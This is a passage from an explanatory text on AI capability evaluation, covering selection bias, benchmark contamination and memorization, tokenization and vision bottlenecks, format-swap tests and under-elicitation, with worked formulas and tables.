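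Surveys of published work also miss many failures. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, and only 103 of these problems remained open. Mathematicians rarely write papers about attempts in which AI made no progress, so these figures don't show that AI makes progress on 86% of the open problems people give it.

### When hunting for failures is the right method

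Safety testers have a good reply to all this: they look for failures because one may be enough to cause serious harm. Random sampling is a very inefficient way to find a rare one. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to one request in 100,000. A random sample of 1,000 requests would miss the problem 99% of the time. For a failure rate p, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about

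3 / p

requests, which in this case is 300,000. Someone who deliberately tries suspicious requests might find the failure in an afternoon, and the developer could then fix it before release.

Attackers also search for weaknesses, so the failure rate on ordinary requests may badly understate the risk they pose. Selected successes matter too, because attackers can make repeated attempts. If a model can design a working cyberattack once in a hundred attempts, a patient attacker can keep trying until it does.

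The argument supports using selected cases to show that a danger exists, but not to compare systems, because the system that testers searched hardest will tend to have the longest list of failures. To address this, Bowman and Dahl suggest a competition that measures how difficult it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. If testers need ten tries to break one model and 1,000 to break another, the number of tries is informative even though testers hand-picked every failure.

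### How to report selected results

Anyone who publishes selected results should state the selection rule. For a filtered benchmark, this means naming the models used for screening and giving the number of attempts each had, what counted as a failure, and the date. Scores for those models should come from fresh attempts and be reported separately from the rest. Phan and colleagues published most of this for HLE, so readers can work out what the screening did.

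Readers also need to know how many questions or problems were tried, including abandoned ones. A company that wants to claim a success rate can fix its list of problems and its budget in advance, then report the result for every problem, as Adamczewski and Bloom did. For a failure found by hunting, readers need to know how many prompts the testers tried before it appeared.

The most useful addition is a score on a random sample of the unfiltered questions. In the example with 10,000 questions, a random sample of 500 would give an error rate of 3.9%, give or take about 1.7 points, which is easily precise enough to show that the 21% came from the filtering. But the sample can only be as representative as the pool it comes from. HLE's question writers competed for prizes by trying to stump models, so even a random sample of their 70,000 attempts would be harder than ordinary academic work. A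 claim about general academic ability must be based on questions written without models' weaknesses in mind.

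## Checking for memorized answers

Even a fair set of questions gives a misleading score if the model was trained on the answers. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It happens easily because developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which includes old exams, benchmarks and worked solutions.

### What a leak does to a score

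Suppose a model has memorized a share c of the questions on a test, and its true success rate without that help would be p. It gets all the memorized questions right and a share p of the others, so its observed score is

observed = c + (1 − c)p

Rearranging gives the correction:

p = (observed − c) / (1 − c)

If the observed score is 80% and the model has memorized 30% of the questions, the true rate is 0.50 / 0.70, or about 71%.

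The correction requires c, which people outside the company that trained the model almost never know. The formula also assumes that the model never fails a memorized question. If it gets only 90% of them right, the true rate in the example rises to 76%. The formula further assumes that the memorized questions are as hard as the rest. If they are so easy that the model would have got 95% of them right anyway, the true rate is about 79%, and the leak barely raised the score. Finally, the formula assumes that seeing the leaked questions doesn't help the model with the others, but it often does.

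If a model has memorized a fraction c of the questions and its true success rate is p, the leak raises its score by c(1 − p), so the gain is largest where the model is weakest. With 30% of the questions memorized, a model with a true rate of 90% gains 3 points and one with a true rate of 40% gains 18.

Since equal errors cancel out, a leak distorts a capability profile only when it adds more points in one domain than in another, as in these invented examples:

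| | True scores, A and B | Share memorized, A and B | Observed scores, A and B | True difference | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False peak | 60, 60 | 50%, 0% | 80, 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Hidden gap | 80, 40 | 0%, 60% | 80, 76 | 40 | 4 |
| Equal shares | 80, 40 | 30%, 30% | 86, 58 | 40 | 28 |

Old public exams are likely sources of a false peak, because past papers and their answers are widely available online. In the second row, the leaked test is in the model's weak domain, and the weakness almost disappears. Memorizing the same share of both tests, as in the last row, also makes the profile look smoother, because the weaker domain has more room to gain.

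### Practice on the same kind of question

Developers can also raise a model's benchmark score without using any of the benchmark's questions, by training it on many others in the same style. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) further trained Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, on half of the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on those questions and by about as much on the half it had not seen. In a more realistic mixture, with about four reworded MuSR questions in every 10,000 training examples, accuracy on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points.

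The correction formula counts success on unseen questions as true ability, so it would miss the gain on them. In a sense this success is true ability, because the model can solve more new problems of this kind. A resulting peak is therefore not spurious, as a peak caused by memorized answers would be. But it would be a mistake to credit the peak to better reasoning in general.

The evidence that the gains stay narrow is weaker than the evidence that they spread within a benchmark. Olmo 3 did not improve on a related set of detective puzzles, but it scored only 28%, close to the roughly 24% expected from guessing. The puzzles may have been too hard for any improvement to show. The size of the effect also varied. On MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, training on reworded versions of half the questions added only 7 points on the other half.

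### Searching the training data

The usual way to look for contamination is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4, but neither search catches a reworded question.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched for "semantic duplicates", training examples that would teach a model to solve a test question even though the wording differs. They searched all the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training and 1% of the data from the first stage. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of a set of problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together removed about 11% of those for CodeForces and less than 1% of those for MBPP.

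The evidence that the filters failed is more convincing than the estimate of how many questions leaked. One of the MBPP duplicates is a routine that flattens a nested list, which a programmer could meet in any introductory course. A language model also decided which pairs counted as duplicates, and in a sample checked by people, it wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. With 100 candidates for each question, an error rate of 1% would give 63% of questions at least one false match. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, which should have removed many of the errors.

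*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other material that can give away an answer, including fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic training data, which may remain after a developer deletes the original question. Sometimes exact copies of questions remain too. Olmo 3's developers reported results on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, but the model's training data contained at least 49.5% of the test questions. The developers have since corrected the mistake.

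Some benchmark designers add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find and remove any file containing it from training data. If a model can recite the string, it was probably trained on the file or a copy. But the string works only if developers filter for it, and filtering misses copies that someone has pasted into a forum without the string, as well as answers that were public before the benchmark existed.

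### Comparing old questions with new ones

Testers who lack access to the training data can compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff. This is how observers noticed that GPT-4 did far better on old programming problems than on recent ones.

A lower score on recent questions may only mean that they are harder. To check, testers can give both the old and recent questions to an older model whose training ended before either set appeared. If a new model scores 85% on the old questions and 65% on the recent ones, and the older model scores 50% and 45%, about 5 points of the new model's 20-point drop probably come from difficulty. The estimate is rough, because a difference in difficulty that lowers a weak model's score by 5 points may lower a strong model's score by more or less.

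Dates can mislead in other ways. Developers may add newer data late in training, and a question in this year's exam may be a lightly revised version of one from ten years ago. An agent with web access can also look up an answer published after its training ended.

### GSM1k, a freshly written twin

A more careful approach is to write a new test that matches the old one as closely as possible. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM-8K, a set of elementary-school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. After further checks, they kept 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM-8K, and called the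 set GSM1k.

To see whether the two sets matched, they asked people to pick out the one new problem mixed in with four old ones. People were right 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models trained before GSM-8K came out also did about equally well on both sets.

The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and those from the French company Mistral did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop didn't mean that a model could only recite memorized answers.

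Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models either had cleaner training data or were good enough at arithmetic problems to solve them without the leaked answers. They lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have protected only that model from contamination. The formula for the gain from a leak also supports this explanation, because a model that can solve 95% of the problems unaided gains at most 5 points, even if it has memorized the whole test. GSM1k therefore shows that memorization made little difference to the leading models' scores, though they may still have memorized some answers.

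The researchers also measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM-8K, as a sign of whether it had been trained on the questions. The rank correlation between this measure and the drop in score was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops was not especially likely to generate the text, but its developers had trained it with synthetic step-by-step solutions, so training aimed at a test can raise a model's score even when it doesn't include the test's questions. Another group of models had been trained on a few GSM-8K questions and showed almost no drop, which suggests that this exposure did little to raise their scores.

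### GSM-Symbolic and the changed numbers

Changing the details of existing questions is much cheaper than writing new ones. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM-8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template in 50 ways. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. In a separate test, they added an irrelevant detail to each question, such as the size of some of the kiwis. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

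| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemma2-9b | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Scores fell for 22 of the 25 models when the test used new names and numbers. They also varied between the 50 versions of the test, and varied more when the numbers changed than when only the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

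The variation between versions turns out to need no such explanation. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that a model with a constant success rate p will still get different scores on different sets of n questions. The expected standard deviation is

√[p(1 − p) / n]

If every question were equally hard, chance alone would give Gemma2-9b's scores a standard deviation of 4.1 points (p = 0.791, n = 100). The published figure is lower, at 3.0 points.

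The new numbers also made some questions harder. One template, about a child's toys, had a total of 62 in the original question and between 100 and 500 in the new versions. Using separate tests of addition, the post estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in this template right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% if the numbers stayed close to the originals. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test, but it isn't safe to generalize from one template.

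In a larger reanalysis, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reached a similar conclusion. They retested 20 of the models and allowed for the fact that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new questions contained larger numbers, and after the researchers allowed for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. Only two models showed a change for which the researchers could find no better explanation than learned patterns.

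Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the blog post's statistical assumptions, which they don't share. The drop may still be real, since 100 original questions are too few to reliably detect a drop of a few points. The safest reading is that some small models from 2024 lost a little accuracy because of memorization, and that part of the reported drop came from harder arithmetic.

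The much larger drops from irrelevant details have a different problem, which is that some of the details may be relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so the experimenters had Opus write 945 new ones. All the models did much worse on these, as in the original study. The experimenters then had GPT-5.5 remove every question in which the added detail might reasonably affect the answer, such as a second price for the same item. On the remaining 117 questions, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

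This suggests that many of the original errors came from ambiguous questions. But GPT-5.5 kept the details it found clearly irrelevant, and those may also be the least likely to fool other models, which would be adversarial filtering in reverse. The drops were still indistinguishable from zero when a second AI auditor kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, which eases this concern, but an audit by people would be more convincing.

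### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

For more recent models, the best-documented case of contamination is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task is a real problem from one of 12 public software projects, and the model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. AI companies routinely reported scores on it when they released new models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting these scores.

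One reason was that many of the tests were faulty. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the task description, and others checked for features that the description didn't request. The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 struggled with, but the flawed tasks, about 82 in all, still make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time, 80.9%.

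The other reason was that models knew details that the tasks did not give them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. If all 31 solutions depended on memory, memorization added 6.2 points to the model's score.

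OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized details of each task, with up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some of the original fixes, sometimes word for word. The fixes had been public for years in the projects' own code, so a canary string in the benchmark would not have kept them out of the training data.

These results prove exposure, but they don't give a value for c, so nobody can use the formula to correct the scores. Faulty tests lower a model's score and memorized fixes raise it, so a reported peak in programming could be too high or too low. Comparing two models is no more reliable, because one may remember more of the fixes than the other.

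OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

### Peaks that memorization can't explain

Some of AI's most impressive results come from problems with no published answer. The International Mathematical Olympiad uses new problems every year, so the systems that solved five of the six in 2025 could not have learned the official solutions beforehand. The open Erdős problems that Adamczewski and Bloom used had no known solutions. These results are strong evidence that models can do more than repeat memorized answers, although six contest problems are a small sample and models seldom solve open ones.

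Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) built a broader test, *TheoPhysEval*, by asking specialists in many areas of theoretical physics for problems with answers that were unpublished and hard to guess. The test has 50 calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. One requires adapting a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, then solving the new equations numerically. The researchers did not discard problems that AI could solve, so the scores are not affected by the adversarial filtering that lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

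GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right when it could search the web, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Without the web, it got 46. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 with or without the web. The graders had first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but the specialists found that the errors were in their own solutions.

Removing web access had little effect, which suggests that the models had memorized much of the physics literature. They solved some problems that depended on formulas from papers they could not look up. This kind of memorization differs from contamination because the models still had to adapt the formulas to problems whose answers they had not seen. Physicists also rely on formulas they have learned. The peak is therefore real, but it reflects both knowledge and calculation, which the test can't separate.

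Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once in each condition, and with 50 problems the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's 98% success rate runs from about 90% to nearly 100%. They also can't rule out leaked answers, because some of the specialists had used AI tools while preparing their solutions. But even if GPT-6 Astra had memorized ten of the 50 answers, the correction formula would lower its rate only to 97.5%. The result covers only well-defined calculations. The researchers found that current agents were poor at choosing interesting problems and at changing direction when a problem proved too hard.

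Comparing these scores with results on *Physics* (2025), a public benchmark of university-level problems, shows how much a fresh test can reveal. The figures are percentages:

| Model | Public university problems | Unpublished problems, with web | Unpublished problems, without web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.4 | 98 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.2 | 54 | 50 |

The two models are about 2 points apart on the public benchmark and more than 40 points apart on the unpublished problems. Part of the reason may be that DeepSeek's model had memorized the public test or trained on similar questions. But the unpublished problems are also much harder, and a model can be excellent at university physics without being able to do research calculations. Telling these explanations apart would require a new set of university problems, like the set Zhang and colleagues wrote for elementary-school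 arithmetic.

The TheoPhysEval problems will not stay fresh for long either. Anyone can now download them, and the solution to one has appeared in print since the experiment. Testers who use them on a model trained in 2027 will have to check for contamination again.

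## Checking the input format: tokenization and vision

Memorized answers raise a model's score, but inputs it can't read properly lower it. A model that misreads a bar chart but then does the arithmetic correctly gets the same zero as one that can't do arithmetic. This is a perception bottleneck, a failure to read the input correctly that looks like a failure at a later step, such as reasoning.

### What a model gets instead of letters

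A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, chunks that are often several letters long, and passes the model a number for each chunk. It might cut "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model then receives three numbers instead of the ten letters a person sees, so to count the letter "r" it must have learned from its training data how each chunk is spelled.

That makes the question harder for a model, but still answerable. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the count for a word is the sum of the counts for its tokens:

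"r" in "strawberry" = 1 in "str" + 0 in "aw" + 2 in "berry" = 3

A tokenizer has a limited vocabulary, so a model could in principle learn the letter counts for every token and add them up. A model that miscounts has either not learned the counts or failed to combine them.

The best-known early evidence that tokens affect scores comes from long addition. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The tokenizer for both models cut long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 became 830, 208 and 0. Adding 3529456 (352, 945, 6) gives 11831536 (118, 315, 36), which has an extra digit, so its groups don't line up with those of the numbers being added. Writing the numbers with commas forced the tokenizer to group the digits from the right, as people do, and raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's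 from 84.4% to 98.9%.

Hash signs and dollar signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, while separators that kept the left-hand grouping didn't help. These results count against two other explanations for why commas helped, that they are common in printed numbers and that they give the model more tokens to compute with. GPT-3.5's mistakes also followed a pattern that general weakness at arithmetic would not produce. When the answer was longer than both of the numbers being added, the model got only 8.25% of the sums right without commas, and nearly all its wrong answers had an error in the fourth digit, where the second token begins.

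These models are long obsolete. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison by changing the tokens without changing the text. Grouping digits from the right raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on ten-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2%, removing more than half of its errors. Giving it one token per letter raised its accuracy at counting letters only from 66.5% to 73.5%, removing about a fifth of its errors.

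The second result may understate the harm that tokenization does, because the model had not been trained on words split into single letters. On 20 ordinary benchmarks, its performance fell by about a fifth when the text was split this way. Still, the model miscounted a quarter of the time even when it received every letter separately, so tokenization is not its only problem.

### Where models stand on letters

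Larger tests also suggest that tokenization is only part of the explanation. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models of the GPT-4o generation on questions about words of four to ten letters. The number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with whether a model counted a letter correctly (−0.05 on average). The length of the word (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31) had stronger correlations. Tokens had a clearer effect on questions about position. Models were worse at finding the first occurrence of a letter if it was inside a long token (−0.23). GPT-4o counted letters correctly 89% of the time but located the first occurrence only 65% of the time.

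By October 2026, mid-sized open models had nearly mastered the simplest text tasks. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. On four tasks (stating a word's length, saying whether it contains a letter, recognizing palindromes and picking the longest of several strings), the larger models scored at least 90% in 25 of 32 combinations of task and model set-up when the prompt included four worked examples. The best score was 6.75% on a task that involved copying the characters between two numbered positions in a document of several hundred words. But most people would also lose their place while counting 1,500 characters by eye, so without a human baseline this score is not evidence of a gap between models and people.

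Larni and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to tokenization. Without written reasoning, models gave the right length for 97.7% of English words that were a single token and for 46.2% of those with six or more tokens. With reasoning, the figures were 100% and 75%. However, words with more tokens are also longer, and Uzan and Pinter's results suggest that length alone makes a word harder. Random strings of the same length provide a more informative comparison. Tokenizers cut these into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 letters instead of 3.2, which should make the letters easier to identify. Across all the tasks, English and random text differed significantly in 25 of 197 comparisons, and random text was easier in 23 of those. Token size therefore seems to matter sometimes, but it made no detectable difference in most comparisons.

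Neither study covers the frontier models of late 2026, but Dai and Fan (2026) tested some of them in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. The 205 models in their test had to count identical items, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas. Typically, a model counts almost perfectly up to some limit and then fails abruptly. The median limit was 50 items, the highest was 627, and Claude Fable 5's was 317. The format can change the limit substantially. One frontier model could count to 89 when commas separated the items, but only to 19 with section signs (§).

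Even so, format explains little of the difference between models. Dai and Fan tested 16 models with 11 formats, and the choice of model accounted for 77% of the variation in the logarithm of the limit, while the choice of format accounted for 6%. In six open models, a simple statistical readout recovered the exact count from the early layers 69 to 96% of the time, but was much less accurate by the last layer. The count was partly lost after the model had read it, so misreading the input doesn't explain the whole failure.

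The "strawberry" question is a poor guide to current AI. Mid-sized models now make few mistakes counting letters in short words, but even frontier models still struggle to count exactly over long inputs.

### Describing each picture first

Images raise the same problem on a larger scale. ARC puzzles are meant to test reasoning, but a solver that sees the coloured grids as pictures must first make out the shapes. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate perception from reasoning in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*.

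In the first stage, a model describes each image separately, so it can't compare images to work out the rule that connects them. In the second stage, a model gets all the descriptions and the original images and solves the puzzle. If the descriptions help, the model was probably missing something in the images.

Wang and colleagues used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC has small ARC-style grids. Bongard-LOGO shows two groups of drawings and asks which group a new drawing belongs to. ACRE shows which objects make a board light up and asks what will happen with a new combination. These are the success rates in per cent:

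| Puzzles | Model describing | Model solving | Images only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 8.05 | 20.13 |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 62 | 73 |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 22 | 34.5 |
| ACRE | GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5 | 22 | 82.5 |

In the last row, LLaVA-1.5, a weak open model, did nearly as well with GPT-4o's descriptions as GPT-4o did alone (93%). These descriptions closed 60.5 of the 71 points between the two models, even though LLaVA-1.5 still did the reasoning.

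Mini-ARC gives much weaker support to the idea that perception is the main obstacle. GPT-4o still failed four puzzles in five after it had described every grid. Its descriptions may have been wrong, and an inspection of 50 puzzles suggests that many were, but the same inspection also turned up a good deal of faulty reasoning:

| Mini-ARC, sample of 50 | Images only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|
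| Perception errors | 39 | 24 |
| Reasoning errors | 5 | 13 |
| Solved | 6 | 13 |

Perception errors fell by 15, but the model solved only seven more puzzles. Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so a puzzle that GPT-4o misread counted as a perception error even if GPT-4o could not have solved it after reading it correctly. Across the samples from all three sets, perception errors fell by 41 but failures fell by only 24. Their estimate that perception causes about 80% of failures is therefore an upper estimate of the share that better perception would fix.

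The descriptions may also contain part of the solution. Describing each image in isolation keeps the rule out of the descriptions, but the prompts told the model to attend to things people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. Choosing the right features is a large part of solving such a puzzle, and a description that begins "a green L-shape above a red square" already excludes many other ways to divide up the grid.

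The study also can't explain low ARC scores in general, because most published results come from models that receive the grids as rows of numbers rather than images. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave recent open models 1,600 new puzzles in this form, and the best model got 63.5% of the answers right. It scored 83% when the rule depended on the centre of the grid, but 33% when it had to count. Rows of numbers may also make shapes harder to recognize, since a vertical line is split across several rows of text, but the remaining errors can't come from misreading an image.

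GPT-4o dates from 2024 and LLaVA-1.5 from 2023, and some later models are far better at vision. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash counted dots in a picture with at least 80% accuracy up to about 150 dots, compared with 7 for GPT-5 mini and 3 for Grok 4.20. Leading models' score of 10.6% on *An Exam for Active Observers* shows that progress has also been uneven across tasks.

### Repairing perception and reasoning separately

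Two studies from late 2026 measure both perception and reasoning as bottlenecks, so that the test favors neither explanation. In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a method they call PARA, which tries two repairs on the questions a model gets wrong. To repair perception, a stronger model describes the image and the original model tries the question again with that description. To repair reasoning, the original model describes the image and the stronger model answers from the description alone. The second repair counts only if the stronger model can also answer from the image itself.

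Whichever model writes the description doesn't see the question, so it is less likely to include part of the answer. It still could, since a thorough description of an economics graph might well say where the two curves cross. Yang and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions leave out too much information. Models answered almost as well from their own descriptions as from the images, scoring 0.1 to 3.4 points lower on average.

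They applied the method to four open models and 17 benchmarks, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna for the repairs. For each repair, the table gives the lowest and highest share of wrong answers fixed among the four models. The shares overlap because the repairs fix some of the same errors.

| Benchmark | Better perception | Better reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with figures) | 15–24% | 6–9% |
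| MMMU (university subjects) | 41–51% | 52–64% |
| Average of all 17 | 43–48% | 33–43% |

MathVista is supposed to test mathematical reasoning, yet in all four models better perception fixed more errors than the other repair did. The published figures imply that the two repairs together fixed only about 18 to 26% of the errors. Roughly three quarters or more remain unexplained, so the result doesn't show that most of the errors were perceptual.

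The small overall lead for perception is also doubtful. Yang and colleagues counted a perception repair as successful if the model answered correctly either from the description alone or from the description and image together. With two stronger models, the perception repair gets four chances per question, while the reasoning repair gets two. On multiple-choice questions, extra chances produce some correct answers by luck.

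The second study finds more trouble with reasoning. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) names its test after W. V. Quine's puzzle about what an unknown word refers to. A model sees one picture of an invented creature that belongs to a category and several of creatures that don't. If the others share its texture and pattern, its shape must define the category. The model then has to sort new pictures.

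For 16 open models, the researchers compared three conditions: the model works from its own list of each creature's attributes, from the true list, or with the rule supplied. They then calculated

perception gap = score with true attributes − score with own attributes

reasoning gap = score with the rule − score with true attributes

Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on members and non-members, so guessing gives 50%. Two of the larger models show how different the results can be:

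| Model | Own attributes | True attributes | Rule supplied | Perception gap | Reasoning gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 71.4 | 77.7 | 100 | 6.3 | 22.3 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 68.1 | 95.9 | 100 | 27.8 | 4.1 |

The reasoning gap was larger in 12 of the 16 models. The exceptions were the four largest InternVL models, and in one of them the two gaps were nearly equal.

However, the subtraction is a poor measure of perception when a model reasons badly, because a model that can't use correct information won't gain from receiving it. Qwen3-VL 2B scored 46% with the true attributes, worse than guessing, so its perception gap of about 1 point is almost no evidence of how well it perceives images. The method is most informative for models like InternVL3.5 38B, which reason well enough for better perception to raise their scores.

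Ogata and colleagues did not split the errors of the two commercial models they tested by type. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 88.6% and Gemini 4 Argon 90.4% when told that the category depended on shape, texture or pattern. Without that hint, they scored 71.4% and 74.8%. Much of their difficulty was therefore in knowing what to look for, which doesn't fit neatly into either type of error.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is a separate weakness. They asked models questions such as how tall a bottle is in a picture that also contained an object of known size, such as an identity card. When asked directly, models recognized such objects more than 99% of the time, and commercial models knew 96% of the relevant facts about them. But many models did not use the objects unless someone pointed them out. Some errors may instead have come from imprecise measurement, since the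 strictest scoring allowed an error of only 5%.

In these results, the share of AI failures on visual puzzles caused by misperceiving the image depends on the model and the test, so they don't support a general rule that perception is the cause. For frontier models, that share is mostly unmeasured.

### The format-swap test

A tester who suspects a format problem can keep the problem, change its format and see whether the score moves. People should get both formats too. The formula for unevenness then works with two formats in place of two tasks:

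format effect = (AI in format 1 − people in format 1) − (AI in format 2 − people in format 2)

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) come close to supplying all four numbers in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They gave OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, 480 simple ARC-style puzzles both as text and as images. The human scores come from an earlier study that used images.

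| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% |
| People | not tested | 73% |

On text, o3 scores 4 points higher than people do on images, but when both are given images, it scores 67 points lower. Calculating how much the format changes the gap between o3 and people also requires people's score on text, which is missing. If people scored 73% on text, as they did on images, the change would be about 72 points. If rows of digits cut their score to 40%, it would be about 105. Wang and colleagues state that people find such rows far harder, which is plausible, but they offer no human data to support this.

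The two formats must also contain the same information. In the text version, the digits 0 to 9 stand for colours, which gives the colours an order they don't have in the pictures. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer. About 27% of o3's correct answers to the text puzzles came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. Testers could remove the clue given by the digits' order by assigning digits to colours at random each time they present a puzzle.

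When o3 could run Python code, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the image puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. Judging by correct grids alone therefore understated o3's ability at abstraction on images, although it overstated that ability on text.

Changing the format usually changes something else too, such as the length of the input or how familiar it looks. Singh and Strouse's separators are a good example of how to check for this. People tested on an unfamiliar format need comparable help with it, including practice and enough time. Given rows of digits, many would probably draw the grid with coloured pencils. The tester should allow this if, and only if, the model may write code to convert an image into numbers.

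If the model's score rises in the new format and people's scores stay the same, the old format was lowering the model's score. If the model's and people's scores rise or fall together, one format is harder for both. If the model does badly in both formats, the tester should look for another cause.

### Is a format failure a real gap?

One could argue that o3's 5.6% on images shouldn't count against its reasoning, because it solved most of the same puzzles as text. A tester can make almost anyone look incompetent by choosing an awkward format. If a person struggled with rows of digits, nobody would conclude that they can't reason.

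That argument applies only when the score is used to measure reasoning. Someone who photographs a wiring diagram and asks which cable to disconnect needs a model that can read the photograph. For this user the gap is real whatever its cause, and a score from a text version of the task would hide it.

The gap matters less in practice when the user can avoid it. Adding commas to a number is easy. A financial analyst can often give the model the spreadsheet behind a chart, so poor chart reading does little harm. The person with the wiring diagram has no text version, and producing one would require the ability that the model lacks.

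The same low score can therefore be an accurate warning to users even if a capability profile attributes it to the wrong ability. If a format swap shows that the model can solve the problem once it has the right information, the profile should list the score under visual perception. Until someone has run the swap, the profile should name only the task, such as "solving grid puzzles from images", and not claim to know which ability failed.

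## Getting the model's full ability: prompts, tools and harnesses

A model that reads its input perfectly may still score far below its ability because of how the testers set it up. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. It covers the wording of the prompt, the tools, the computing budget and the harness, which is the software around a model that passes it inputs, tools and memory during a test. Too little elicitation (under-elicitation) lowers the score, and if it costs more points on one task than on another, it distorts the profile:

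measured unevenness = true unevenness − (points lost on A − points lost on B)

In this invented example, people do equally well at coding and puzzle games, and the model at its best would too. A bare set-up lowers the model's score by 10 points on coding and 50 on the games, because the games depend more on remembering what happened earlier.

| Set-up | Coding | Games | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
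| Well tuned for both | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Well tuned for coding, bare for games | 80 | 30 | 50 |
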